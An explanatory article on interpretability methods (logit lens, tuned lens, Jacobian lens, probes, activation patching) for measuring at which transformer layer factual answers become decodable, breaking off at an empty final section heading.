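# The depth at which transformers recall facts, as seen in layer-by-layer readouts

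## What a transformer does with a factual prompt

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every candidate for what comes next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a fixed series of steps called layers. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a competent model ranks "Paris" first. The prompt doesn't contain the word "Paris", so the model has to supply it from its weights, the numbers set during training, in a process researchers call factual recall.

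A transformer's layers run in order, so we can ask how many must run before the answer is present. One way to find out is to take the vector the network has computed partway through and convert it into words, which gives a readout. The answer can be "present" in several senses, and what a readout establishes depends on which one is meant. These senses are easiest to tell apart by following the prompt through the network from start to finish.

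### From words to a running sum

The model first splits the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words are usually one token, while rarer names are split into several. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). If each of the five words in the France prompt is a single token, the prompt has five positions, two of which matter throughout this report. The subject position is the last token of the entity that the prompt asks about, here "France". The final position is the last token of the prompt, here "is", from which the model predicts the next word.

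The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In the largest GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 entries. Each layer then uses attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) to update the vector at every position, without changing the number of entries.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights over the available positions, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from them, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that which position a head copies from is separable from what it copies. A mask stops each position from receiving information from later ones, so the state at "France" can draw on "The capital of" but not on "is". If the prompt were "France has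 as its capital", the state at "France" would contain no information that the question is about a capital.

A head in layer 15 is also limited to what earlier layers have computed. If the state at "France" gains information in layer 20, that head cannot use it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a head may therefore have to compute something that another position also computes, but too late for the head to use.

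The MLP works on one position at a time. It computes

W_2 σ(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2

where h is the vector at that position, W_1 and W_2 are weight matrices, b_1 and b_2 are constant vectors, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The first matrix maps the vector onto a larger set of hidden units, typically four times as many as the vector has entries. The second maps the active units back to the original length. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, offers a way to read this as memory. In his idealized example, the first matrix detects that "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, and the resulting activation scales a stored row of weights that adds "plays basketball" to the state. The input is only a trigger, and the content comes from the weights. A real network does not devote one unit to each fact, since it represents far more features than it has units, but Beckmann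 argues that the same reading holds for directions in the vector space.

Both components add their output to the vector that was already there. Write h_l for the state at a position after layer l, and f_l for everything that layer l adds, attention and MLP together. Then

h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1))

and, going back to the embedding h_0,

h_l = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + … + f_l(h_(l-1)).

(The formula leaves out the position index, but because of attention, f_l at "is" depends on the states at all five positions.) This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer writes into it persists unless a later layer cancels it. They saw hints that some MLP units and attention heads do this by writing the negative of what they read.

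### Why a middle layer can be decoded at all

After the last layer, number L, the model normalizes the state at the final position, which brings the vector to a standard scale. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product is one score, or logit, per token, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, write the output in a form that brings out the role of a middle layer. With the sum running over the layers still to come, it is

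logits = W_U · norm(h_L) = W_U · norm( h_l + f_(l+1)(h_l) + … + f_L(h_(L-1)) ).

The model computes its final answer from the middle state h_l plus the terms that the remaining layers add. The logit lens, the simplest method for reading a middle layer, omits those terms and applies the final normalization and unembedding directly to h_l. Since h_l has the same dimension as the final state, both steps work as usual and produce a full ranking of the vocabulary.

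The sum also lets one split a preference between two words into contributions from each layer. For a given prompt, normalization amounts to dividing by a single number s, once its other fixed operations have been folded into the rows of W_U. Apart from a constant that does not depend on the prompt, the lead of "Paris" over "France" in the output is

(1/s) · (w_Paris − w_France) · (h_0 + f_1 + … + f_L)

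where w_Paris and w_France are the two rows. Each layer pushes the lead up or down by some amount. Stopping early changes s, but s is positive, so it affects how large the lead is and hardly ever which word has it. For this reason the rank of a word in a middle layer is a sturdier quantity than its probability.

This algebra doesn't guarantee that the ranking will make sense. The blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), notes that a network could carry out the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its vectors arbitrarily at each layer. It would lose no information, but the unembedding would produce gibberish everywhere except at the end. The post suggests two reasons why trained transformers don't do this. A layer of the form x + f(x) passes its input through unchanged by default, which tends to keep the same directions in use from layer to layer.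 Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few large ones.

These are reasons to expect some continuity, but they fall well short of a proof. The same post reports that in GPT-2 the readout stops resembling the input word almost immediately after the first layer. This surprised its author, because continuity had made a gradual shift from input to output seem more likely. How well the final unembedding fits the middle layers depends on the model, and the post adds that some models become much easier to interpret with a modified decoder.

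### Four questions inside "where"

With the parts in place, "where does recall happen?" turns out to run together four questions, which can have four different answers.

The question of storage is which weights hold the association between France and Paris, and the answer is the same whatever prompt the model is processing. Beckmann compares such stored associations to dispositional beliefs, which a person holds even while thinking of something else, and contrasts them with whatever is active in a particular run. Stored associations are hard to locate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that a transformer can represent the same information redundantly in many places, so a component with a strong causal effect may still be a small part of the mechanism. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, also report surprising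 differences between finding influential components and finding the right weights to change.

Retrieval, by contrast, happens during a single run, when the state at some layer and position goes from representing France to representing something about France that the prompt did not contain. The best-known evidence comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Meng, Bau and colleagues corrupted the subject of a prompt with noise, then restored individual internal states to see which ones brought the answer back. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, restoring states at the last token of the subject had a strong effect, which peaked at layer 15 and was due mostly to MLPs. They hypothesize that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject at that token.

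The prediction comes from the state at "is", so attention has to carry information there from "France", though not necessarily the answer itself. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) studied the 12-layer GPT-2 small on 225 prompts about capitals. They found two attention heads, in the layers numbered 9 and 10, that carry the country's name to the final position. A deep MLP then adds a component that turns the state towards the capital. On this account, the model retrieves the capital after attention has moved the country's name, which reverses the order that Meng and colleagues propose. The two steps can also overlap, because one of these heads can map country names to capitals by itself and so does some of the retrieval while it copies. The architecture permits either order, and the studies used different models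 and methods, so both accounts may be right about the cases they cover.

The last question is about decodability, meaning the layer at which a particular readout method, applied at the final position, returns "Paris" to some stated standard, such as first place in the ranking. Lv and colleagues asked a simpler version, comparing only the country with its capital. In their readouts, the country becomes noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtakes it at layer 10.

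Readouts directly measure only decodability, but they support some inferences about retrieval and transport. If the logit lens ranks "Paris" first after layer l, then the layers up to l have been enough to produce a state that favors "Paris", and retrieval and transport have presumably gone far enough on that prompt to yield the answer. This second inference is uncertain because the unembedding contributes associations of its own. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers, only an embedding followed by an unembedding, can still learn which words tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A correct answer in the first layer or two may therefore reflect this kind of word association rather than recall of the fact.

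The absence of "Paris" from the readout at the final position does not show that the model has yet to retrieve it. The model may have retrieved it at "France" and not moved it, or moved it in a form that the unembedding does not map onto the word. Even when a word is decodable, the later layers may not use it, a limitation that Barez and colleagues stress for every readout method of this type.

### Changing a state to see what follows

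Testing whether the model uses a state requires changing it, and the standard technique is activation patching. Researchers take two prompts that differ in one word, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". They run the France prompt and save its internal states, then run the Italy prompt, which gives "Rome". They then run the Italy prompt again, but replace the state at one layer and position with the one saved from the France run, and let the remaining layers proceed. If the output changes to "Paris", the patched state was sufficient to carry the difference between the two countries. They usually repeat this for every layer and position. Curth and colleagues explain how to read the resulting map. Patching must succeed at the embedding of the changed word and at the last layer of the final position, so the informative results come from the layers in between. Later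 layers no longer depend on the "France" position for the country after the layer at which patching it stops working, and the final position has all the information needed for the answer by the layer at which patching "is" starts working. Neither result shows whether the patched state carried "France" or already "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching in the reverse direction, from Italy into France, tests whether a state is necessary for "Paris", and that the two tests can disagree, for instance when the network has a backup. They also note that patching detects only what differs between the prompts, so it misses a component that does the same thing in both runs, such as one that represents that the answer should be a capital city.

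### Comparing models of different depth

Layer 10 is near the end of GPT-2 small but early in GPT-2 XL, so researchers compare models by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Many papers count layers from 0, so the layer 10 at which Lv and colleagues saw the capital overtake the country is the eleventh of twelve, a relative depth of 92%. Dividing 10 by 12 would give 83%. In a 48-layer model, the same mistake would change the result by only two percentage points.

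Comparing models by relative depth can show regularities that are hard to see from layer numbers. Curth and colleagues gave models short stories about families and asked for the relation between two people. In every model they tested, up to 14 billion parameters, words for family relations became readable around two-thirds of the way through, though the exact point varied between model families. But two models that reach an answer at the same relative depth may have taken very different numbers of steps, since two-thirds of the way through is 8 layers in GPT-2 small and 32 in GPT-2 XL.

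## How a prediction is read out of an intermediate layer

Whether an answer appears at layer 20 depends on the method used to turn that layer's state into words. Researchers have several such methods, or readers, and two of them can return different words from the same state. They differ mainly in what they substitute for the remaining layers.

### The logit lens

The logit lens puts nothing there. Its formula is

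LogitLens(h_l) = W_U · norm(h_l)

which is the model's output formula with f_(l+1), …, f_L all set to zero. The readout therefore answers a hypothetical question: which word would come out if no later layer changed the state? The method needs no training.

In the largest GPT-2, the readout often gives a plausible token before it gives the correct one. The prompt in *interpreting GPT* is the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the readout gives "oreceptor" before settling on "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gives "million" and then ends on a comma, although the next word in the text is "billion". Very early layers sometimes give nonsense, such as "Garland". *interpreting GPT* uses the word "lens" as a caution, because the states presumably hold other information that a ranking of the vocabulary can't express.

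The method works less reliably outside GPT-2. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracts little from GPT-Neo, another family of open models, and tried a variant that runs the last layer on the middle state before decoding it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this helped only partly, since the variant gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In two other open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the plain lens's top word was often the word the model had just read, in more than half the layers. On the France prompt, the lens would return "is" at the final position in layer after layer. A researcher might conclude that the model had made no progress on the question, when the lens was a poor fit to those layers.

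Even where the lens gives plausible words, Belrose and colleagues found that it favors some over others regardless of the prompt. They averaged the probability of each vocabulary item over a large sample of text, once for the lens at a given layer and once for the model's final output. Call the model's averages p and the lens's averages q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

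D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

where v runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows when q gives little probability to words that p makes likely. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Four bits mean that the lens gives a word, on a geometric average weighted by p, one-sixteenth of the probability that the model gives it. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

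A bias of that size can distort a depth measurement. If the lens gives "Paris" too little probability on every prompt, "Paris" will seem to appear late on prompts about France, and a word given too much probability will seem to appear early. Belrose and colleagues add that a biased sequence of readouts can't represent a belief being updated on evidence. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction, but anyone who knew the bias could predict the direction of these updates without looking at the prompt.

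### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues trace the trouble to what the omitted layers do on average and to the coordinates in which the middle layers work.

If layers 21 to 32 add roughly the same vector on every prompt, the network can come to depend on that vector. A lens that leaves it out then gives the unembedding a kind of state it never receives in normal use. Adding a constant, b_l, to represent what the skipped layers add on average can correct this.

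Coordinates are harder to repair. A few entries of the state vector vary far more than the others, and they are spread unevenly over the layers. In Pythia-12B, two such entries appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from there on. With these two set aside, the pattern of correlations among the remaining entries still drifts steadily with depth, and across models it often changes sharply at the last layer. The unembedding fits that last pattern. To correct for the drift, Belrose and colleagues multiply the state by a matrix A_l before decoding it:

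TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" gives each layer l its own affine map, which multiplies the layer's state by a matrix A_l and adds a constant vector b_l. The paper calls this map a translator because it converts states from the coordinates of layer l to those the unembedding uses. Training starts with A_l as the identity matrix and b_l as zero, which makes the initial readout the same as the logit lens.

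Training then adjusts A_l and b_l to minimize

average of D_KL( model's final output ‖ TunedLens(h_l) )

over many positions in a text. The target is the model's output, whether or not it is true. If a model believes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the translator lowers its loss by producing "Sydney". Belrose and colleagues chose this target because a reader trained on correct answers can learn facts that the model doesn't know.

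The unembedding stays unchanged, which keeps the translator small. In the largest GPT-2, A_l has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or about 2.6 million, while a new unembedding for each layer would have about 80 million. The translators are trained on general text, taken from the model's own validation data where possible and from the Pile, a large mixed collection, for BLOOM and GPT-2. In the published recipe, training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total. Training all of a model's translators takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

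The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and its predictions fitted the text better at every depth in the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B. It also gave readable predictions for GPT-Neo and BLOOM. A translator trained for one layer usually worked on neighboring layers with a modest loss of accuracy, which was larger where the two layers' correlation patterns differed more. One would expect this if much of the translator's effect is to undo a gradual drift.

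Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model, which a good fit alone doesn't show. They searched for the directions in the state whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed the same directions while running the model and measured the change in its output. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and they found no direction with a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. In Pythia-160M, they also replaced the state's values along the ten most important directions with values from an unrelated text, and compared the shift in each lens's prediction with the shift in the model's. The shifts agreed more closely at later layers, and somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

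### A worked example in two dimensions

A translator's contribution is easiest to see in a model small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a model without normalization has two-entry states and a two-word vocabulary, with unembedding rows (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Rome". At some middle layer, the state is (0, 1) on prompts about the capital of France and (1, 0) on prompts about the capital of Italy. The later layers add (1, −1) on France prompts and (−1, 1) on Italy prompts, so the model answers both correctly.

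The logit lens drops those additions and gets both capitals wrong. On a France prompt "Paris" scores 1·0 + 0·1 = 0 and "Rome" scores 0·0 + 1·1 = 1. A constant alone can't fix this. To put "Paris" ahead on France prompts, it would have to add more than 1 to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", while on Italy prompts it would have to take more than 1 away. A matrix that swaps the two entries corrects both:

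| Prompt | Middle state | Logit lens (Paris, Rome) | State after the swap | Tuned lens (Paris, Rome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (0, 1) | 0, 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0 |
| Italy | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | (0, 1) | 0, 1 |

These numbers fit two explanations. The model may already have the capital by the middle layer, in a form the logit lens misses. The middle layers would then write "Paris" as (0, 1) and "Rome" as (1, 0), and the later layers would only change how the capital is encoded. Or the model may not have retrieved any capital by then. In that case (0, 1) means "France", (1, 0) means "Italy", and the later layers look up the capital. The swap matrix then works as a lookup table with two entries, and "Paris" comes from the translator.

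The removal tests can't show whether the difference between (0, 1) and (1, 0) represents the capital or only the country. In either case, erasing it means that neither the lens nor the model can choose between the capitals. The training target doesn't resolve this either. It discourages the translator from learning facts that the model lacks, but the model already has the capital of France, so the target fully rewards a translator that performs the later layers' computation early.

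A single matrix could plausibly do a lookup. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hernandez and colleagues, who derived linear maps that take a model's representation of a subject to its representation of the answer. Their map for "plays instrument" takes Miles Davis to the trumpet.

But each of those maps serves a single relation, whereas a tuned lens has one translator per layer for all of its training text, very little of which asks for a capital. The translator is also linear, so apart from normalization, the presence of "France" in the state adds the same amount to the score of "Paris" on every prompt, including those that ask for the language or the currency. A translator that mapped countries to their capitals would therefore raise the scores of capitals where they don't belong, and training would penalize it for that.

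These limits are weakest for well-known facts. "Paris" is a likely word in all sorts of text about France, so a translator could easily learn that association. It is much less likely to learn the association between a small town and its river. A correct tuned-lens readout is therefore better evidence that the model has already retrieved the answer for an obscure fact than for a well-known one.

### Trained probes and their controls

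A probe is any classifier that researchers fit to a model's internal states. When they train it on the correct answers to factual questions, it has more chances to learn those facts itself than a translator trained on general text. There is therefore more reason to suspect that the probe, rather than the model, retrieved the answer.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) used such a probe, along with both lenses, to test whether the right answer can be decoded when a model gives a wrong one. They trained the probe on 1,500 questions from PopQA, a collection of facts about people, books, places and other subjects, and tested it on 500. The probe reduces the model's state to 128 numbers, does the same to the embedding of a candidate answer, and multiplies the two lists entry by entry to get a score. It learns to score the right answer above other answers to the same kind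 of question. For a question about a birthplace, all the candidates are birthplaces, so the probe can't find the right one just by recognizing that the answer must be a city.

The right answer counted as readable if its best score in the middle layers (between 40% and 90% of the way through) beat every decoy's best score. There were up to eight decoys, so chance alone would give about one success in nine, or somewhat more with fewer decoys. But training can raise the success rate for reasons unrelated to the facts, for example if the probe learns to favor candidates that come up often. Ruscio and Thompson therefore trained a second probe with the same design, candidates and data split, but marked a random candidate as correct for each training question. Across eight models, the right answer was readable in 10.0–14.9% of the failed questions with this control, about the level of chance, and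 in 27.2–30.8% with the properly trained probe.

The gap shows that the states carry information about the right answers and that the probe isn't exploiting a quirk of the candidate lists, but that information may not be the answer itself. For example, a state might encode only that a person has a Polish name. A probe that has learned to connect Polish names with Warsaw will then often rank Warsaw above other birthplaces. Random labels destroy that connection too, so the control probe scores no better than chance. Ruscio and Thompson describe the procedure as a control on supervision, and note that they kept training and test records apart but did not separate them by subject. Ruling out such clues would require decoys that fit them equally well, such as other Polish cities.

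### Readers that use the later layers

Another approach is to let the model's own later layers do some of the decoding. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a reader of this type, the Jacobian lens. If one nudges an entry of the state at layer l, the entries of the final state move in response, and the Jacobian is the matrix of those responses for very small nudges. The Jacobian lens averages it over a thousand prompts, and over every pair of a position t and a position t′ that is the same or later:

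J_l = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(l, t)

JacobianLens(h_l) = W_U · norm(J_l h_l)

The formula resembles the tuned lens without its constant, and it reduces to the logit lens when J_l is the identity. J_l is computed from the model's derivatives, whereas the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the output. Because J_l includes effects on later positions, the readout can show words the state makes the model likely to produce at some point, as well as candidates for the next word.

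In the two-dimensional example, the Jacobian lens also can't distinguish between later layers that change the notation and later layers that look up the capital. The later layers apply the swap, so the average Jacobian is the swap matrix and the lens returns "Paris" in both cases. Averaging helps in a full-size model, where the later layers look up a capital on very few of the thousand prompts, so the lookup contributes little to J_l.

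*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also compares the lenses on prompts where the model has to compute something that it doesn't output. The tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output word instead of showing the intermediate one. A translator that had taken over part of the later layers' work would behave this way, so the result gives some support to the lookup reading of the worked example. The paper concludes that the tuned lens is less useful than the other two for inspecting internal computation.

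*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares two of the readers on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", using Google's 34-layer Gemma-3-4B. The logit lens shows the word for spider only after layer 26, followed by "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24. This is a single prompt, but the five-layer gap comes entirely from the choice of reader, since the model and its states are the same.

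In roughly the first third of a model, the Jacobian lens's readouts are mostly noise, and its basic form handles only concepts named by a single token. Its value for studying simple recall is also uncertain. The directions it picks out make up what its developers call the J-space, and a summary by Anthropic, whose Claude models they tested it on, lists "recalling simple facts" among the things that don't involve the J-space. If so, a fact's absence from this readout is only weak evidence that the model hasn't recalled it.

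Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) relies more heavily on the later layers. The experimenter patches a saved state into a different prompt, designed to make the model put that state into words. One such prompt lists several words, each followed by a copy of itself, and ends with a placeholder. The saved state replaces the placeholder's state, and the model continues the pattern by naming what the saved state represents. The reply can be several tokens long, so names like "Colosseum" are less of a problem than with the lenses.

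The result of this method depends heavily on the second prompt. If a state that holds only "France" is inserted into the copying prompt, the model should output "France". If the same state is inserted into a prompt that asks for a capital, the model may well output "Paris", because the layers after the insertion can look up the capital. That output would show that the state is enough to identify the country, but not whether it already contained the capital. The same caution applies to language models trained to explain the internal states of models, as in *Activation Oracles* (2025), because they could add facts they have learned themselves to the description.

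### Choosing between the lenses

Most measurements of recall depth use either the logit lens or the tuned lens, and researchers defend both choices. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) measure how early different kinds of words become readable. They use the tuned lens because they consider it more faithful in early layers. In the first few layers, the top predictions are mostly very common tokens such as "the" under the tuned lens, but mostly tokens outside the thousand most common under the logit lens. Gupta and colleagues interpret the logit lens result as a decoding failure. Tens of thousands of tokens fall outside the top thousand, so a readout that is close to random will usually pick one of them.

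But the common words could be an artifact too, since a KL objective gives more weight to frequent tokens, and Gupta and colleagues ran several checks for this. They first averaged each token's probability over many texts. At each layer they examined, the tuned lens's averages matched those of the final output, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in the early layers. This rules out a general inflation of common words but little else, because the training objective nearly requires those averages to match. A translator whose input contains nothing useful can do no better than output the model's average distribution on every prompt. Its averages will then be perfect, and its top word will always be one of the most common tokens, even though the state had no effect on the choice.

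To test whether the translator had merely learned to fall back on "the", Gupta and colleagues trained new translators with that word's weight in the loss cut to a thousandth of normal. "The" makes up 4–5% of the text, and this change gave it about the same influence as tokens ranked between 101st and 1,000th in frequency. If the translator had only learned a fallback, it should now have predicted "the" less often. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" remained the second most common top prediction in early layers, while other tokens from its new frequency class appeared there much less often. This is fair evidence against a simple training artifact, though the experiment reweighted only one word.

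Gupta and colleagues' remaining check doesn't depend on how the lens treats any particular word. On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens shows a layer at which the four top-ranked tokens become the four answer letters. Gupta and colleagues took states from a different task, in which the model labels a text as positive or negative, and patched them into runs on the multiple-choice questions. When the states came from early layers, the model still answered with a letter, but from some layer onward it answered "positive" or "negative". In GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2-7B, this change came at about the depth that the lens had indicated. In Llama 3-8B the two depths didn't match, apparently because near misses, such as a lowercase letter, were among the top four tokens, which made the change appear later in the lens readout.

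Curth and colleagues use the logit lens in their family-relations study because they want to know how close a state is to one from which the answer can be read directly. They object that the tuned lens instead shows what the state would become after further processing. A tuned lens that predicts the output better may be doing more of the later layers' work, so accurate predictions don't answer their objection. They also checked that the logit lens gave meaningful results on their task by adding up the probability it assigned to all admissible answers at each layer.

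The logit lens is likely to overestimate the depth at which a fact is recalled, and the tuned lens is likely to underestimate it. The logit lens uses no fitted map, so when it ranks "Paris" first, the state already favors "Paris" in the coordinates that the model uses for its output. When it ranks another word first, the state may still encode the capital in another form. A negative result from the tuned lens is more informative, because even a map fitted to that layer couldn't extract the answer, but a positive result may be partly due to the map.

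Two studies that use different lenses could report the same rate of readable answers and still disagree about which facts a model had made readable. Ruscio and Thompson compared the failed questions on which each lens could read the right answer. (Their version of the tuned lens fits the final state by regression instead of matching output probabilities.) In Llama-3.2-3B, the two lenses found almost the same share of readable answers, 41.8% and 41.5%. But of the questions that at least one lens marked as readable, both marked only 59%. That was the highest agreement among the eight models, and the lowest was 36%.

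### An error at the last layer

At the last layer, the logit lens repeats the model's own final step, so it must return the model's own answer. Ruscio and Thompson found that an earlier version of their work had failed this test. Common software for running these models returns a list of states, one for each layer, with the final normalization already applied to the last state, and their code applied it again.

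In the models they studied, normalization divides the state by a measure of its size and then multiplies each entry by a fixed weight learned in training. Repeating the division does little harm because it scales all entries by the same factor, but repeating the multiplication changes their proportions. Suppose the two-word vocabulary from before has a final state proportional to (1, 4) and learned weights of 3 and 1. Normalizing once gives a state proportional to (3, 4), so the readout is "Rome". Normalizing again makes it proportional to (9, 4), and the readout changes to "Paris".

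Ruscio and Thompson compared the top word from the doubly normalized states, and from the corrected ones, with the model's actual top choice on 50 questions for each of the eight models. The doubly normalized states matched it in 16–88% of cases, depending on the model, and the corrected ones in 96–100%. Yet the faulty scores had correlated with the true ones at 0.95 or higher in every model, including Qwen2.5-3B, where the top word matched only 16% of the time. A correlation over the whole vocabulary can't detect this kind of error because it reflects tens of thousands of words that had no chance of ranking first. The mistake had led them to report a difference between model families, a claim they have since withdrawn.

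The same mistake would be easy to misread in a plot of answers by layer. The intermediate states in the list have not been through the final normalization, so their readouts would be correct and only the last one would be wrong. The right answer could appear to rank first through the upper layers and then drop at the last one, even though the model gave that answer.

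## What counts as the first appearance of an answer

When researchers decode every layer of a model, they get the answer's rank after each layer. On the France prompt, "Paris" might start at rank 3,000, climb to rank 40 halfway through and reach rank 1 near the end. To say that it appears "at layer 20", researchers need a rule for which layer counts as the first appearance. Several rules are reasonable, so two studies of the same model with the same lens can report different depths.

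Most of the choices concern two quantities. Both need a threshold k, such as 1, 10 or 100, and the answer meets the threshold at a layer if its rank there is k or better. The first-appearance depth is the earliest layer at which this happens:

first-appearance depth = min { l : rank_l(answer) ≤ k }

The stable depth is the layer from which the answer meets the threshold all the way to the output, layer L:

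stable depth = min { l : rank_m(answer) ≤ k for every m from l to L }

### One set of curves, several depths

A hypothetical model has ten layers, with layer 10 as the output, and is given five prompts, A to E. It answers A to D correctly and E incorrectly. On prompt B, the answer reaches rank 1 at layer 5, falls below it at layer 7 and returns to it at layer 9.

| Prompt | Enters the top 10 | First reaches rank 1 | At rank 1 for good |
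|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| E | never | never | never |
| Mean of A–D | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Mean of A–E, with E coded as 10 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 8.8 |

For the four correct answers, the mean depth is 65% of the way through the model if an answer first appears when it enters the top ten, 75% if it must reach rank 1, and 85% if it must also stay there. The depths can't decrease from left to right across the columns, because a token at rank 1 is also in the top ten, and it must reach rank 1 before it can stay there.

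The right threshold depends on the question. Rank 1 suits someone who wants to stop the model early and take its answer. A looser threshold shows that the model has narrowed the vocabulary to a shortlist, though the shortlist may be less specific than it looks. Rank 100 is in the top 0.2% of GPT-2's vocabulary, but a list of 100 tokens has room for about half of the world's capitals.

Prompt B has a first-appearance depth of 5 at rank 1, even though another word leads at two later layers. Its stable depth is 9, although the answer had already led at two earlier layers. Gupta and colleagues use the earliest crossing because they want to measure the minimum computation a token requires. They also measured the last crossing and found similar patterns. Stable depth can be determined only after the whole model has run, because the answer could still drop in rank at any later layer.

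### Rank, probability and the competition

Researchers can also track the answer's probability, which can point to a quite different layer than its rank does. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv and colleagues (2022) gave models idioms with the last word missing, such as "make a mountain out of a", and decoded each layer. For idioms that GPT-2 Large completed correctly, the final word's average rank improved from around 3,000 to close to the top by layer 20 of 36, but its average probability was still below 0.1. The probability then climbed steeply, to more than 0.6 at the output. Judged by rank, the answer first appears about 56% of the way through the model, much earlier than if the threshold is a probability of 0.5. Haviv and colleagues saw the same two phases in factual statements that the models completed correctly, such as "The native language of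 Jean Marais is French".

An answer with a probability of 0.1 ranks first if every other token has a lower probability, while an answer with 0.4 ranks second if another token has 0.5. When ranks are averaged over prompts, a few bad ranks can dominate the result. If 99 answers are at rank 1 and one is at rank 3,000, the average rank is about 31.

Another criterion combines rank and probability. *LLM Microscope* (2025), which uses layer readouts to estimate whether a model's answer is correct, records whether the output token belongs to the "top-p" set, the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to p. It uses values of p from 0.5 to 0.99. The set may contain a single token when the probabilities are concentrated, but when they are nearly flat, the 0.99 set contains almost the whole vocabulary and nearly any token qualifies. An answer could therefore "appear" in an early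 layer only because that layer's probabilities are nearly flat, then drop out as the probabilities become more concentrated in later layers.

The meaning of "rank 1" depends on which tokens are ranked. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) applies the logit lens to questions with four options and ranks only the four option tokens. The correct option can then be at rank 1 while thousands of other tokens have higher scores, and a random ordering would put it there a quarter of the time. Rank 1 in the full vocabulary is far less likely to occur by chance, so the depth found with one kind of ranking is a poor guide to the depth found with the other.

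### Which token stands for the answer

The lenses rank individual tokens, but an answer such as "New York City" has three. Haviv and colleagues and Ruscio and Thompson both track only the first token of a multi-token answer. But "New" also begins New Delhi and New Zealand, so its reaching rank 1 doesn't show that the model has selected New York City. In Ruscio and Thompson's data, Llama-3.1-8B ranked the expected first token highest on 142 of 500 questions, and its full answer was wrong on 18 of those 142.

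A leading space can also matter, because GPT-2's vocabulary has separate tokens for "Paris" with and without one. After "The capital of France is", the model normally produces the version with the space. Someone who tracks the other version is following a token the model is unlikely to output, and may conclude that the answer appears late or not at all. To avoid this, Ruscio and Thompson tokenize the prompt, a space and the answer as one string, then take the first token after the prompt.

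Many answers also have more than one acceptable name. If the answer key lists "Netherlands" first and the model replies "Holland", a researcher who tracks only the first name will record a failure. When Ruscio and Thompson accepted the first token of any listed name, the share of questions with a correct first token rose by 2.8 to 4.8 percentage points across eight models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 28.4% to 33.2%. Tracking whichever name ranks highest would solve the problem, but answers with more names would then have more chances to cross the threshold.

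A readout at the final position of the prompt will miss the answer if the model's reply doesn't begin with it, however well the model knows the fact. Models without instruction training often start with introductory words when they have no examples to imitate, so the answer arrives a few tokens later. For this reason, Ruscio and Thompson put three solved questions before each prompt. With that format, the share of fully correct replies that began with an accepted answer token ranged from 96.3% to 100% across models.

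### Answers that never appear

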